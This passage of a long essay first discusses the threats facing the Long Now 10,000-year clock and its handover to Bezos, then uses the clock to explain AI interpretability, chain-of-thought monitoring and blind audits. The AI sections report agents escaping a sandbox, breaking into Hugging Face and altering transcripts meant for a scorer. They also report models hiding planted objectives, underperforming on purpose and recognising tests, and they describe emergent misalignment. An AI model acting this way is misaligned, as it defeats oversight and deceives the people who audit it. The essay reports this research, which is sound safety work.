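Hillis thinks people are a bigger threat to the clock than decay or loss of power, and a clock in a city would have many more visitors than the one in Texas. On the Long Now Foundation's page, he argues that people scrap things that stop mattering to them, while a thing that matters "turns into a symbol and must eventually be destroyed". He thinks an object can escape both fates by being large and worthless, like Stonehenge, or by getting lost.

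### How good is the argument?

A structure can matter a great deal to people without being destroyed, as some Japanese temples have shown. In *The Data of Long-Lived Institutions*, Rose describes temple buildings that have stood for about 1,400 years because people kept the roofs on and replaced worn parts.

People may still destroy an object that has nothing worth stealing if they hate what it stands for. In 2001 the Taliban spent weeks using dynamite and artillery to destroy the Buddhas of Bamiyan, giant figures carved into a cliff in Afghanistan that contained nothing to sell. Rose told Heaney that it was hard to imagine a more innocuous religious symbol. He added that the foundation also has an ideology, long-term thinking, and doesn't want it to become threatening to anyone.

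The pyramids survived a similar attack because of their bulk. In 1196 a sultan of Egypt set out to demolish them, starting with the smallest of the three at Giza. His workmen gave up after eight months, leaving a gash in one side. The clock can't rely on this kind of protection, because a single bent shaft can stop it.

For the clock to have an even chance of lasting ten thousand years, the risk of a fatal attack would have to stay below about 1 in 14,000 a year. If a fatal attack came every thousand years on average, the clock's chance of surviving ten thousand years would be about 1 in 22,000.

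The clock would be safer if it were lost, but that would defeat its purpose. The Long Now Foundation wants it to be "famous enough to become iconic", and Longreads' *Chimes at Midnight* (2025) gives its coordinates to the nearest arcsecond, or about 100 feet. Its location could be forgotten only if a great deal of other knowledge were lost too.

### Distance as a defense

The nearest airport is several hours away by car, according to The Paris Review's *Objects of Despair* (2019), and the entrance is 1,500 feet above the desert floor. In *10,000 Years*, Hillis (2019) calls the clock an "anti-monument" because it is hidden and visitors are always too close to photograph it properly. This may help protect it from people who destroy symbols, since they usually want an audience and an explosion inside a mountain would give that audience little to see.

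Distance protects less well against thieves who have plenty of time, because nobody is near enough to hear them. Egyptian kings hid their tombs in a desert valley and posted guards, but robbers still emptied nearly all of them. Tutankhamun's tomb kept most of its contents because debris covered the entrance and people forgot where it was.

The builders can't keep the site remote. The mountain had no roads when they started, so they built some, and thieves could drive on them too. Rose points out in *"How do things last?" Part 2* (Eagleman, 2026) that Blue Origin's Texas launch site is just in front of the same mountain range. A town could grow up around the spaceport, or an enemy could target it with a missile in wartime.

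### What the metal is worth

The clock's titanium, sapphire and stainless steel are worth much less as scrap than as clock parts, so using them is consistent with the design rule "Don't tempt thieves." By 2019 the mountain held about 60 tons of machinery, with the clock roughly half installed. If all of it were 316 stainless steel, at a little under a dollar a pound, a scrap dealer might pay about $100,000, or about a quarter of 1% of the $42 million that Bezos had budgeted. The pendulum, which Physics Today puts at 110 kilograms of titanium, might fetch a few hundred dollars. To collect this money, thieves would have to cut up thousand-pound wheels and carry the pieces down a mountain.

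These are today's prices, though. People who had lost the ability to make steel would value 60 tons of it far more, and they might be glad to do the work. In the Middle Ages, Romans dug holes all over the Colosseum to get at the iron clamps between its stones.

The drive weight could be the part that most tempts thieves if it is the bronze egg the foundation describes. Bronze is easy to melt, and people melted down nearly all the large bronze statues of ancient Greece. The egg is also the first part a visitor reaches on the stairs, and the clock can't run without it. The stone disks of the earlier design were a better choice for preventing theft.

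The optical parts may tempt thieves, who may not know that synthetic sapphire is much cheaper than the gemstone. Rose told Eagleman that the clock has the largest sapphire lens ever ground, while Hillis describes the big lens as quartz. Either way, the lens is famous, which makes it valuable to collectors. *Is this what long-term thinking looks like* describes a steel-rimmed jade door at the entrance, but the foundation now mentions only metal doors, which are less likely to interest a thief.

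Rose has considered the opposite approach, giving thieves something to steal. He told Heaney about an "ablative layer" of valuables that looters could take without harming the clock. The pyramids lost their gold and smooth casing stones but kept their shape, and looters at the Taj Mahal spent their time prying out jewels instead of burning the building down. In 2013 the team had not decided whether to line the chambers with gold or jewels. That would be risky in a 12-foot shaft full of gears, because people prying jewels off the walls could easily damage the machinery. Valuables near the entrance would be safer but would still give thieves a reason to come.

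### Meddlers and winders

The foundation expects children to climb on the clock and hackers to test how it works or breaks. Large, heavy parts can withstand much of this. For example, a child hanging from a thousand-pound wheel won't bend it. A pebble between two gear teeth is more serious, and if the wheel turns only once in several decades, the person who dropped the pebble will never learn what it did. The rule to expect human interaction covers only non-malicious interaction, so it doesn't protect against sabotage.

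Animals will also interfere with the clock. Rose told Eagleman that the builders have already had to deal with rodents at the site, and gave a nest in the mechanism as an example of a problem nobody had planned for.

The bells are meant to make people want to come back. Rose described the ringing to Heaney as a celebration that somebody has wound the clock. This reward is hardest to earn after a long period of neglect, when the clock most needs attention. Two or three people who found the weight at the bottom would have to wind it all the way up, perhaps for an hour or two, before they heard anything. Winding is also only a small part of maintaining the clock, and a visitor can hear the bells and leave without noticing a worn bearing.

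### The handover to Bezos

In the summer of 2026 Hillis announced that the Texas clock was "now in the hands of Jeff Bezos", whose team would complete it, finish commissioning it and prepare it for visitors. Bezos already owned the site and had paid for most of the work, and an older Long Now Foundation page describes him as active in designing the visit. The main change is that the foundation, which has members and a board, no longer runs the project.

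Hillis gives few details of the new arrangement.

| Question | What is known | What Hillis's update leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Bezos and his team have it | Who takes over after Bezos |
| Land | Bezos owns the ranch | Whether the clock has legal protection if someone sells the ranch |
| Money | Bezos provided the "primary funding" | The final cost, and any fund for upkeep |
| Access | Bezos plans public visits, with priority for Long Now members | Opening date, price and number of visitors |
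| Care | Bezos's team will finish the clock | Who will look after it, and any role for the foundation |

Bezos personally assured Hillis that members would have priority. Rose told Heaney in 2013 that the clock had been for the public from the beginning, but that the amount of security was still an open question.

The published cost has hardly changed in more than a decade. In 2011, Tweney reported Bezos's own figure of $42 million. VanderMey's *About Jeff Bezos's 10,000 year clock* (2013) gives "at least" that much, Fortune (2018) repeats it, and Marketplace's *A clock for the next civilization* (2023) gives roughly $40 million. Bezos already expected to exceed the budget before workers had cut any stairs, so the later figures probably repeat the old budget. Fortune also calls him one of several backers, but Rose said in 2019 that a single person had funded the clock at every stage.

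Little is publicly known about the clock's legal protection. Marcus reports in *Eternity Now!* that Bezos bought his Texas land through companies named after explorers, such as James Cook L.P. Under American law, a charitable trust or a conservation easement (a permanent limit on how owners may use land) can offer stronger protection than ordinary ownership because it can bind later owners indefinitely, but Hillis mentions neither.

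Even these would last only as long as the courts that enforce them. Rescapement's *Jeff Bezos and the 10,000 Year Clock* quotes Bezos as saying in 2011, "Over the lifetime of this clock, the United States won't exist." Since 1800, Spain, Mexico, the Republic of Texas, the Confederacy and the United States have all claimed this part of Texas. The Apache, who lived there before, lost it to the US Army.

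### Who will look after it?

Rose has long thought that creating an institution to last alongside the clock would be harder than building the clock. People have made objects that survived for 10,000 years, but no organization has lasted nearly that long. The Catholic Church, one of the oldest, has lasted almost 2,000 years.

He considers the second generation the most dangerous time, because by then an organization is no longer new and not yet old enough for people to value its age. The Long Now Foundation's *Long-lived Institutions* divides the clock's ten thousand years into 400 generations of 25 years. By that count, the handover came just after the first generation ended. Rose had already left the foundation after 26 years. *Long-lived Institutions* also reports board member Katherine Fulton's view that such a transition depends heavily on the rules an organization adopted when it began.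 If that applies to the clock, the arrangements Bezos makes in the next few years will matter more than later ones.

Rose's research into old companies gives some idea of how these arrangements might look. In a survey of 5,500 companies more than 200 years old, 3,100 were in Japan and 90% had 300 employees or fewer. Among 1,000 companies more than 300 years old, 23% were in the alcohol business. He concludes that old companies tend to serve basic needs and avoid growing too fast. In his conversation with Eagleman, he adds that they adapt to each generation and have someone who tells their story. Some English cathedrals, for example, have a "keeper of the fabric" who can explain every change to the building.

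The survey doesn't show that staying small helps companies last, because far more than 90% of all companies have fewer than 300 employees. Rose also studied only survivors, and without knowing how many breweries failed, we can't tell whether brewing is a safe business or just a common one. The advice about storytelling is harder to test, but it fits the clock well because a caretaker who knows why the bearings are dry won't oil them.

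A rich owner can pay for repairs more easily than a foundation that, as of 2019, had no endowment. But one person's money doesn't guarantee that anyone will train successors. The Ise Shrine in Japan shows how a community can do that. Builders have put up a new copy of the shrine on a neighboring plot every 20 years for more than a thousand years. Each time, older carpenters teach the craft to younger ones, who will lead the work the next time. The Texas clock, by contrast, can wind itself and needs very little care, so nobody has to learn how it works. The closest thing to Ise would be for each generation to build another clock, as Hillis now hopes to do at a less remote site.

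### Is it any use as a clock?

People will look after the clock only if they think it is worth having, and some critics doubt that it is. In *Why a 10,000 year clock is being built under a mountain* (The Conversation, March 2018), the philosopher Graeme A. Forbes says the clock could be the world's most inaccurate and is "roughly as useful stopped as it is ticking". Other clocks became more precise because people needed them to catch trains or find their position at sea, but nobody needs a clock in a mountain for such purposes.

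Forbes also gives the usual reply that clocks can be symbols. People give them as retirement presents and put them up as public art. Gibbs adds that a typical cesium clock, though highly accurate, lasts no more than 20 years. Stewart Brand goes further and treats uselessness as an advantage. Marcus quotes him as saying that nobody can argue with the pyramids "because they're not rational".

The objection is correct about the clock's practical value, and the designers more or less accept it. It is less convincing as a reason not to build the clock, because they never meant people to use it for telling the time. But if the clock is meant as a symbol, they should be willing to say how they would know whether it works. Rose told Heaney that even people who call the clock a waste of resources are thinking ten thousand years ahead, so it is already achieving its goal. By that standard the clock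 can't fail, since every reaction counts as success. Hillis has offered a better test. Longreads quotes him as saying that the clock will be worth building if it inspires a tenth of Silicon Valley's engineers to spend a tenth of their time on long-term problems. That would be 1% of the engineers' total working hours. Nobody seems to have measured whether this has happened, and Rose admitted in 2019 that the foundation's influence was difficult to measure.

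### A rich man's monument

Marcus, who had already been refused a tour, drove for three days to see the clock and got no farther than the gate of Bezos's 300,000-acre ranch. He calls the clock and Bezos's rockets "spectacular monuments to nothing", built by people who have little to say about the scarcity and insecurity they helped create. Ialenti's *Keeping Time Into The Great Beyond* collects similar criticism. In 2012, the philosopher Michelle Bastian contrasted the clock with the "clock of Amazon", meaning one-click orders and hurried warehouse work. In 2020, the political scientist David Karpf called the 10,000-year clock a "Gilded Age distraction".

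The clock's defenders mostly answer that it is cheap. Rose compares its cost to that of one Hollywood film, and Ialenti points out that *The Smurfs 2* cost $105 million. Marcus's own figures also support this defense. By 2021 Bezos had given $791 million to environmental groups, nearly 19 times the clock's budget, so the clock hardly replaced his other giving.

Critics object less to the cost than to one man deciding what a monument to everybody's future looks like and who gets to see it. Rose replies that no government would fund anything so strange, and that the world is better for having some strange projects. Ialenti adds that cathedrals and pyramids also came from privilege and still fascinate people. Both replies are reasonable, but Bezos has living critics, unlike the pyramids' builders, who died 4,500 years ago.

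This objection also matters for the clock's survival. Hillis says the clock "doesn't really have an agenda", which should make it less of a target. But if people come to see it as Bezos's clock, anyone angry at him or at billionaires has a reason to attack it. Opening the site to the public would probably reduce that risk more than locks would.

### Does thinking in millennia weaken responsibility?

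Forbes objects mainly to the ten-thousand-year timescale. He favors thinking decades or centuries ahead, but argues that on a scale of millennia the things people care about, such as pensions, railways and countries, stop seeming to matter. He writes, "The result is paralysis, rather than responsibility." Marcus makes a more political version of the argument, saying that a distant horizon lets powerful people feel responsible without giving anything up now.

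Rose agrees with Forbes that a time horizon can be too long, but they differ on how long is too long. Rose told Heaney that on a scale of millions or billions of years, human experience becomes so trivial that nobody can act in any meaningful way. He thinks that over ten thousand years, people can still learn from the past and keep options open for later generations.

The project's favorite story supports Forbes's position. In the Long Now Foundation's *Millennium Clock*, Hillis tells how carpenters in the 19th century replaced the beams of a dining hall at New College, Oxford, with oaks planted for that purpose in 1386. The college has since disputed that anyone planted the trees for the hall. Even if the story were true, it would describe planning less than 500 years ahead, the kind of long-term thinking Forbes recommends.

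Hillis's own experience is the best evidence for Rose's side. He says global warming was abstract to him until he had to allow for melting ice caps in the clock's design. Thinking further ahead made a present problem more real to him, which is the reverse of what Forbes predicts. But Hillis spent decades on the calculations, so a visit of one day may not have the same effect. In the same interview, he predicts that people will certainly end problems like world hunger within a few centuries, though not within a few years. Readers might take that as a reason to start work on hunger now or as permission to leave it to others.

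## Inspecting an AI system's dispositions

A stranger who examines the Texas clock can work out most of what it will do. The matching question for an AI system is whether examining it can reveal its dispositions, meaning its stable tendencies to act in certain ways across situations.

Watching an AI system work isn't enough, because some dispositions appear only in rare situations. Inspecting a clock's parts can reveal a rare action long before it happens. In Schwilgué's astronomical clock in Strasbourg, anyone who finds the gap in the century wheel can tell that the calendar will skip a leap day in 2100. An inspector of an AI system would similarly like to find a tendency, such as misleading one group of users, before anyone in that group has used the system.

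### Visible weights that explain very little

Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. The Texas clock has about 10,000 parts, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has roughly 70 billion weights. Anyone can download the model and print all of its weights, but reading them at one per second would take about 2,200 years.

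Size isn't the main difficulty, though. Each neuron in the network does simple arithmetic. It multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, combines the results and gets a single number, its activation. It then adds something to a shared list of numbers that later parts of the network read:

contribution = activation × v

Here v is a list of numbers that is the same for every input. An inspector could check every step with a calculator. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in 2023 that it understood this mathematics exactly, but not why it produces the behavior people see.

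Gears are easier to interpret than a neural network's weights because a tooth count has a meaning of its own. A pair of gears changes a rate by the same fraction wherever the clockmaker puts it, and if a gear train ends in one turn every 88 days, an astronomer will recognize Mercury's orbital period. A weight of 0.03 can't be interpreted alone, because its effect depends on the neuron's inputs and on what thousands of other neurons do next. No designer chose the weight, either. Training repeatedly changes all the weights by tiny amounts to improve the model's output.

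The equation-of-time cam is the part of the clock most like a language model, because a visitor can measure every curve on it without learning why the curve is there. The cam's designers can explain its shape, though, and an astronomer could recalculate it. A language model's inner workings can also be measured, but people designed almost none of them, so no designer can explain them in the same way.

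### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

An obvious first step is to pick a neuron, collect the texts that activate it most, and look for what they have in common. This has often failed. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in InceptionV1, an earlier image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

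The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. If that is right, a single neuron is the wrong thing to look at. Bricken and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity of the first as a sum:

activity ≈ baseline + f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + …

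Each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, which researchers call a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once, so most f's are zero for any given token. The researchers studied a layer of 512 neurons in the small model and used 8 billion samples to split the layer's activity into anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features. The features were much easier to describe than the neurons, but researchers were now studying an approximation of the model.

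### Tracing one answer

Features also let researchers follow a model's internal steps, much as a repairer follows the clock's gears from the weight to the escapement. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced the model's neurons with learned features, gave it a prompt, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They then tested the resulting diagram by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

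In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Partway through, features for Texas became active and combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because changing that step changed the answer as predicted.

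The method gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also explains only one answer at a time. A disposition is a pattern across many situations, so an inspector would have to trace many answers and have some idea beforehand of which ones to trace.

### The return to single neurons

Several groups returned to studying neurons in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description based on neurons can be as sparse as one based on autoencoder features. They also built a method for tracing a model's steps directly through its neurons, without the approximate copy.

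*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence for superposition. One example is the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Other neurons seem to develop new uses from old ones during training. One that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. An inspector who saw only the first and last of these uses would think they were unrelated.

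Because a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, Cammarata counts each direction, or "pole", separately. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and tools. Cammarata also says the newer figure depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

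Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead studied what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of the Gospel of John. An automated description of what activates this neuron didn't mention John, although the neuron's effect is simple. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a model spreads a single fact over many neurons, so an inspector usually has to change many of them to make the model get the fact wrong. Most of those neurons, they found, represent something related to the fact.

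Cammarata's colleagues then tested whether short descriptions of neurons could predict what the neurons do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a passage about Colorado, for example, is much easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron.

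*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to and still understand very little about how they work together.

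In each layer of a model, Tigges and colleagues switched off all but the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts the model had selected for a token, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In a model with 40 such layers, that would still leave 12,800 neurons for every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models. The share of neurons a model needed fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. If this continues in bigger models, inspectors will have more neurons to examine, even if each one is easy to describe.

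Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself may be the most useful way to find its dispositions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that changes a finished model's behavior. The differences helped an auditor find behaviors that the fine-tuning had added. This method requires a copy of the earlier model, and it can't reveal a disposition that both versions share.

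### Could developers train models to be readable?

Hillis made the clock transparent by choosing parts that people could understand. AI developers could similarly try to train models to be easier to understand, instead of trying to decipher them afterward.

Bricken and colleagues tried limiting how many neurons could be active at once, but this didn't make the neurons readable. To see why, suppose a model has one neuron, which can only be on or off, and its text contains four equally common patterns, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next word. The usual measure of error is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right word.

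- If the neuron responds only to A, the model is certain after A and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average error is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
- If the neuron responds to A and B alike, the model always has to guess between two words. Its average error is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Training reduces error, so it favors the neuron that performs two functions, even though the model did not need to represent many concepts with few neurons.

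In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few links to others. They could then identify the few connections a model used to close a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it, much as a visitor to the Clock can follow a gear train. But such models need far more computing power than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, so they are unlikely to replace the largest commercial models.

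Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1, an image model, were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the training data and model size the same but added architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. This was a side effect of the changes, and a future change could presumably remove it in the same way.

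### Turning activity into words

An inspector who wants to know what a model was doing at a particular moment may not need to understand every neuron. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words the activity in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce later. It averages this effect over many places in many texts, some of which contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, got more reliable readings by sorting the activity into clusters and largely discarding the clusters that gave poor readings.

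The J-lens gives single words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get whole descriptions using two copies of the model being inspected. The first copy turns a list of activations into text, and the second is trained to rebuild the list from that text alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about the activations.

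A weakness of this training is that it doesn't reward the text for being true. A description could contain a false statement that helps the second copy, or the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training progressed, and they checked their main findings with other methods. An inspector should probably treat a description as a lead to follow up.

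Even so, this line of work has changed what the large interpretability teams do. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its activity into text was working well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defense. By the clock's standard this change is a retreat, because reading a translation of what a machine is doing doesn't show a visitor how it works.

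### Reading what the model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this "chain of thought" is the easiest thing to read. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes argued that developers should monitor it. On a hard problem, a model may need the written text as working memory, so a harmful plan is likely to appear there. They also called this opportunity fragile, because training that rewards reasoning for looking good could make it a less accurate record of how the model reaches its answers, and future models might reason without words.

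There are already signs of this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A break-in in July 2026 showed both the value and the limits of written reasoning as evidence. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* how OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, if it had been running.

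Afterward, two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had expected a scorer to read these transcripts and had looked for ways to edit or delete them. METR found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved.

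The written reasoning was therefore potentially good for raising an alarm, which takes only one revealing sentence out of thousands. It was less useful for reconstructing what happened, because investigators have to trust the whole record and the agents had altered part of it. Henry thinks somebody should also have examined the model's internal activity, but admits that the tools for reading such a long and complicated episode are still at an early stage.

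### Blind audits

The inventors of a method can usually find examples where it works. A fairer test is to plant a disposition in a model and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it using the method.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a test in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and to hide that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. In another 2025 test, auditors who could use the models but not examine their internals failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming. Tests like these are hard to repeat with human auditors, because someone who has learned the answer can't take part again.

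Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them run far more tests. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious AI system with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong or secretly favoring one country. They planted each behavior in two ways, with 3,000 example conversations that showed it or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, also in two ways, one of which added a direct penalty for confessions. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

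The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The auditor made 16 attempts on every model, so each figure in the table summarizes 896 investigations.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
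| Nothing | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with varied prompts | The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with varied prompts | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with varied prompts | The auditor supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester | The agent reads conversations that another auditing program has already held | 30.9% |
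| Honesty steering | The tool adjusts the model's activity to make its answers more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools put the model in unusual situations, where its training not to confess has less effect, and don't examine its internals. A helper model writes many different prompts for them. Without the helper, the tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them badly. The agent never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

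Tools that read or change a model's internal activity helped only with the easier models. For models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the milder training against confessing, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

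An internal tool, a sparse autoencoder, helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in one version of the model. The agent found it in only 1 of 16 attempts by chat. With the autoencoder, it saw features related to regulation, asked about them and succeeded in 8. But the agent didn't always follow up on such evidence. Another model wrote programs that cheated on impossible coding problems by memorizing the expected answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint, yet the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

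Someone who looked at the cam without knowing astronomy would fail in the same way, because seeing the relevant part doesn't help an inspector who can't think of what it might be for. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model, so a stronger agent might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have already reported better results with their text descriptions. On a benchmark built around one deliberately misaligned model, agents that could read the descriptions did better than agents that couldn't, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

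Real dispositions may be harder to find than planted ones, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave a small, recognizable trace inside a model, while a tendency that develops throughout training may be spread much more widely. Ten guesses is also more than an auditor could expect when telling a company whether a model is safe to release.

### Tools that need inspecting too

A visitor can inspect one of the Clock's gears with a ruler, but nearly every method for inspecting a language model uses another neural network. That network may be a sparse autoencoder, a translator of the model's activity, an agent that runs the audit, or a judge that scores it. If the result is wrong, the fault could be in the model or in any of these tools.

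Some of these faults are easy to miss. A sparse autoencoder can score well on the usual measures even on an untrained network with random weights. In Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, honesty steering often made models confess to flaws they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions. A human auditor could easily have believed them.

An inspector can test what a tool reports without relying on the tool. If the tool describes a neuron as responding to Colorado, the inspector can write new passages about Colorado and measure the neuron's activation, using only the model's own arithmetic. Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions this way and wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The inspector can also switch a neuron off and see what changes. Both tests work without an understanding of how the tool reached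 its answer, just as a clockmaker can test a stranger's theory about a wheel by turning it.

These checks work best for small claims. No equally simple experiment can show whether a model is honest, because nobody can try every situation in which it might lie.

### When a model recognizes a test

The clock also behaves differently when somebody is there, because its dials update only when a visitor turns a wheel. The visitor can see that wheel and follow the shafts it drives. But when a language model behaves differently during a test, the cause may be a detail in the prompt that nobody noticed.

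In one of AuditBench's planted behaviors, the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that use the model's internal activity helped. User sampling, in which the model writes the user's message, did help because the model tends to reproduce the kind of user that appeared in its training data. The invented users said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent something to test next. It found the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

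A model that recognizes tests in general is a bigger problem, because it could behave well in every audit and differently afterward. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, descriptions by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in anything it wrote, including its reasoning.

Henry argues that testing fails on a model that behaves differently when watched, but that reading what the model computes may still work. Opus 4.6's recognition of a test was visible internally, which is some evidence for this. However, an inspector can't learn from that alone how the model would have acted if it had believed the situation was real. To find out, researchers can suppress the internal signal for "this is a test" and rerun the test, but they have to be sure that they have found the right signal and that suppressing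 it changes nothing else.

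## Repairing and updating an AI system's dispositions

If an inspector finds that an AI model misleads some of its users, its developers have no single part to replace, as a clock repairer would with a bad gear. They usually correct the model by fine-tuning it, which can change a great many weights at once.

A careful repair has four steps, and each resembles one of the clock's rules.

| Step | What the developers do | Closest clock rule |
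|---|---|---|
| Change the fault | Fine-tune on better examples, or delete the part responsible | Separate functions |
| Rehearse | Try the same change on a smaller model | Working models at any size |
| Check for side effects | Test behavior that should have stayed the same | Allow inspection |
| Go back if it fails | Load the weights saved before the change | Expect restarts |

Developers can rehearse before they touch the full-size model, just as the clock's builders tried the bell wheels in aluminum first.

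### A narrow change with wide effects

The clock's functions are separate so that a repairer can change the calendar without disturbing the pendulum. In a language model, training that changes one behavior can also alter others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes and did not warn the user. When they asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about plain facts, although nothing like this was in the training examples. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behavior that conflicts with human values or the developers' intentions.

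The published rates of misaligned answers depend on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions it had picked afterward for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. The 6% figure better indicates how far the fault had spread.

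Betley's team also trained two comparison models, one on secure code and the other on examples in which users asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Since the insecure code was identical, the model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled the bad behavior. The most powerful, a "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others respond to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona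 feature made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on insecure code can reduce the model's error by strengthening a malicious character, because such a character would write it. But the same character also gives bad medical advice. The closest equivalent in the clock would be to correct Venus's position by speeding up a shaft that drives all the planets.

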